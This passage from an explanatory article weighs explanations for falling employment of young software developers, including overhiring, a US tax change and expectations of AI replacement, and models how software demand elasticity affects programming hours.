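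| Companies hired too many people in the pandemic, then interest rates rose | Vacancies doubled before they collapsed | Hiring stays low long after borrowing gets cheaper |
| From 2022, US tax law made companies spread their deductions for software development over several years | The timing fits | Hiring doesn't recover after Congress reversed this for domestic work in July 2025 |
| Employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to replace programmers | Executives repeated such forecasts in public | Companies that ignored the forecasts cut just as much |

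Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate the first explanation from the others by comparing workers within the same company, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole company equally. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI still fell 13% relative to those in the least exposed jobs. This is the best evidence that AI contributed to the decline. But the comparison can't rule out that companies hired too many programmers in 2021 and later cut them while keeping their other young staff.

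If the last explanation in the table is right, a forecast of obsolescence can deprive people of jobs even when it is false. Employers could discover the mistake later, but by then a graduate who couldn't find a first job may have left for another profession.

The News International also reports the worry that junior developers will lose the simple work they used to learn on. Some companies have started testing applicants' skill with AI and want developers who can manage code generation. This changes the job, and it could leave employers short of experienced people in ten years if they stop training beginners now.

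Demand for programmers also depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Ewerlöf expects the price of most software to collapse. Suppose programmers become *g* times as productive, the price falls by the same factor, and software purchases grow by a factor of *g*^*e*, where *e* measures how strongly buyers respond to the price. The hours of programming then change by a factor of *g*^(*e* − 1). If productivity doubles, those hours fall by 29% when *e* is 0.5 and rise by 41% when *e* is 1.5. Nobody knows the value of *e* for software in 2026, and the growth in jobs between 2000 and 2019 is only a rough guide, because the tools of that period still needed a person for every change. Extra demand creates no programming hours for work that agents do unaided, which was about 12% of code changes at Google in October.
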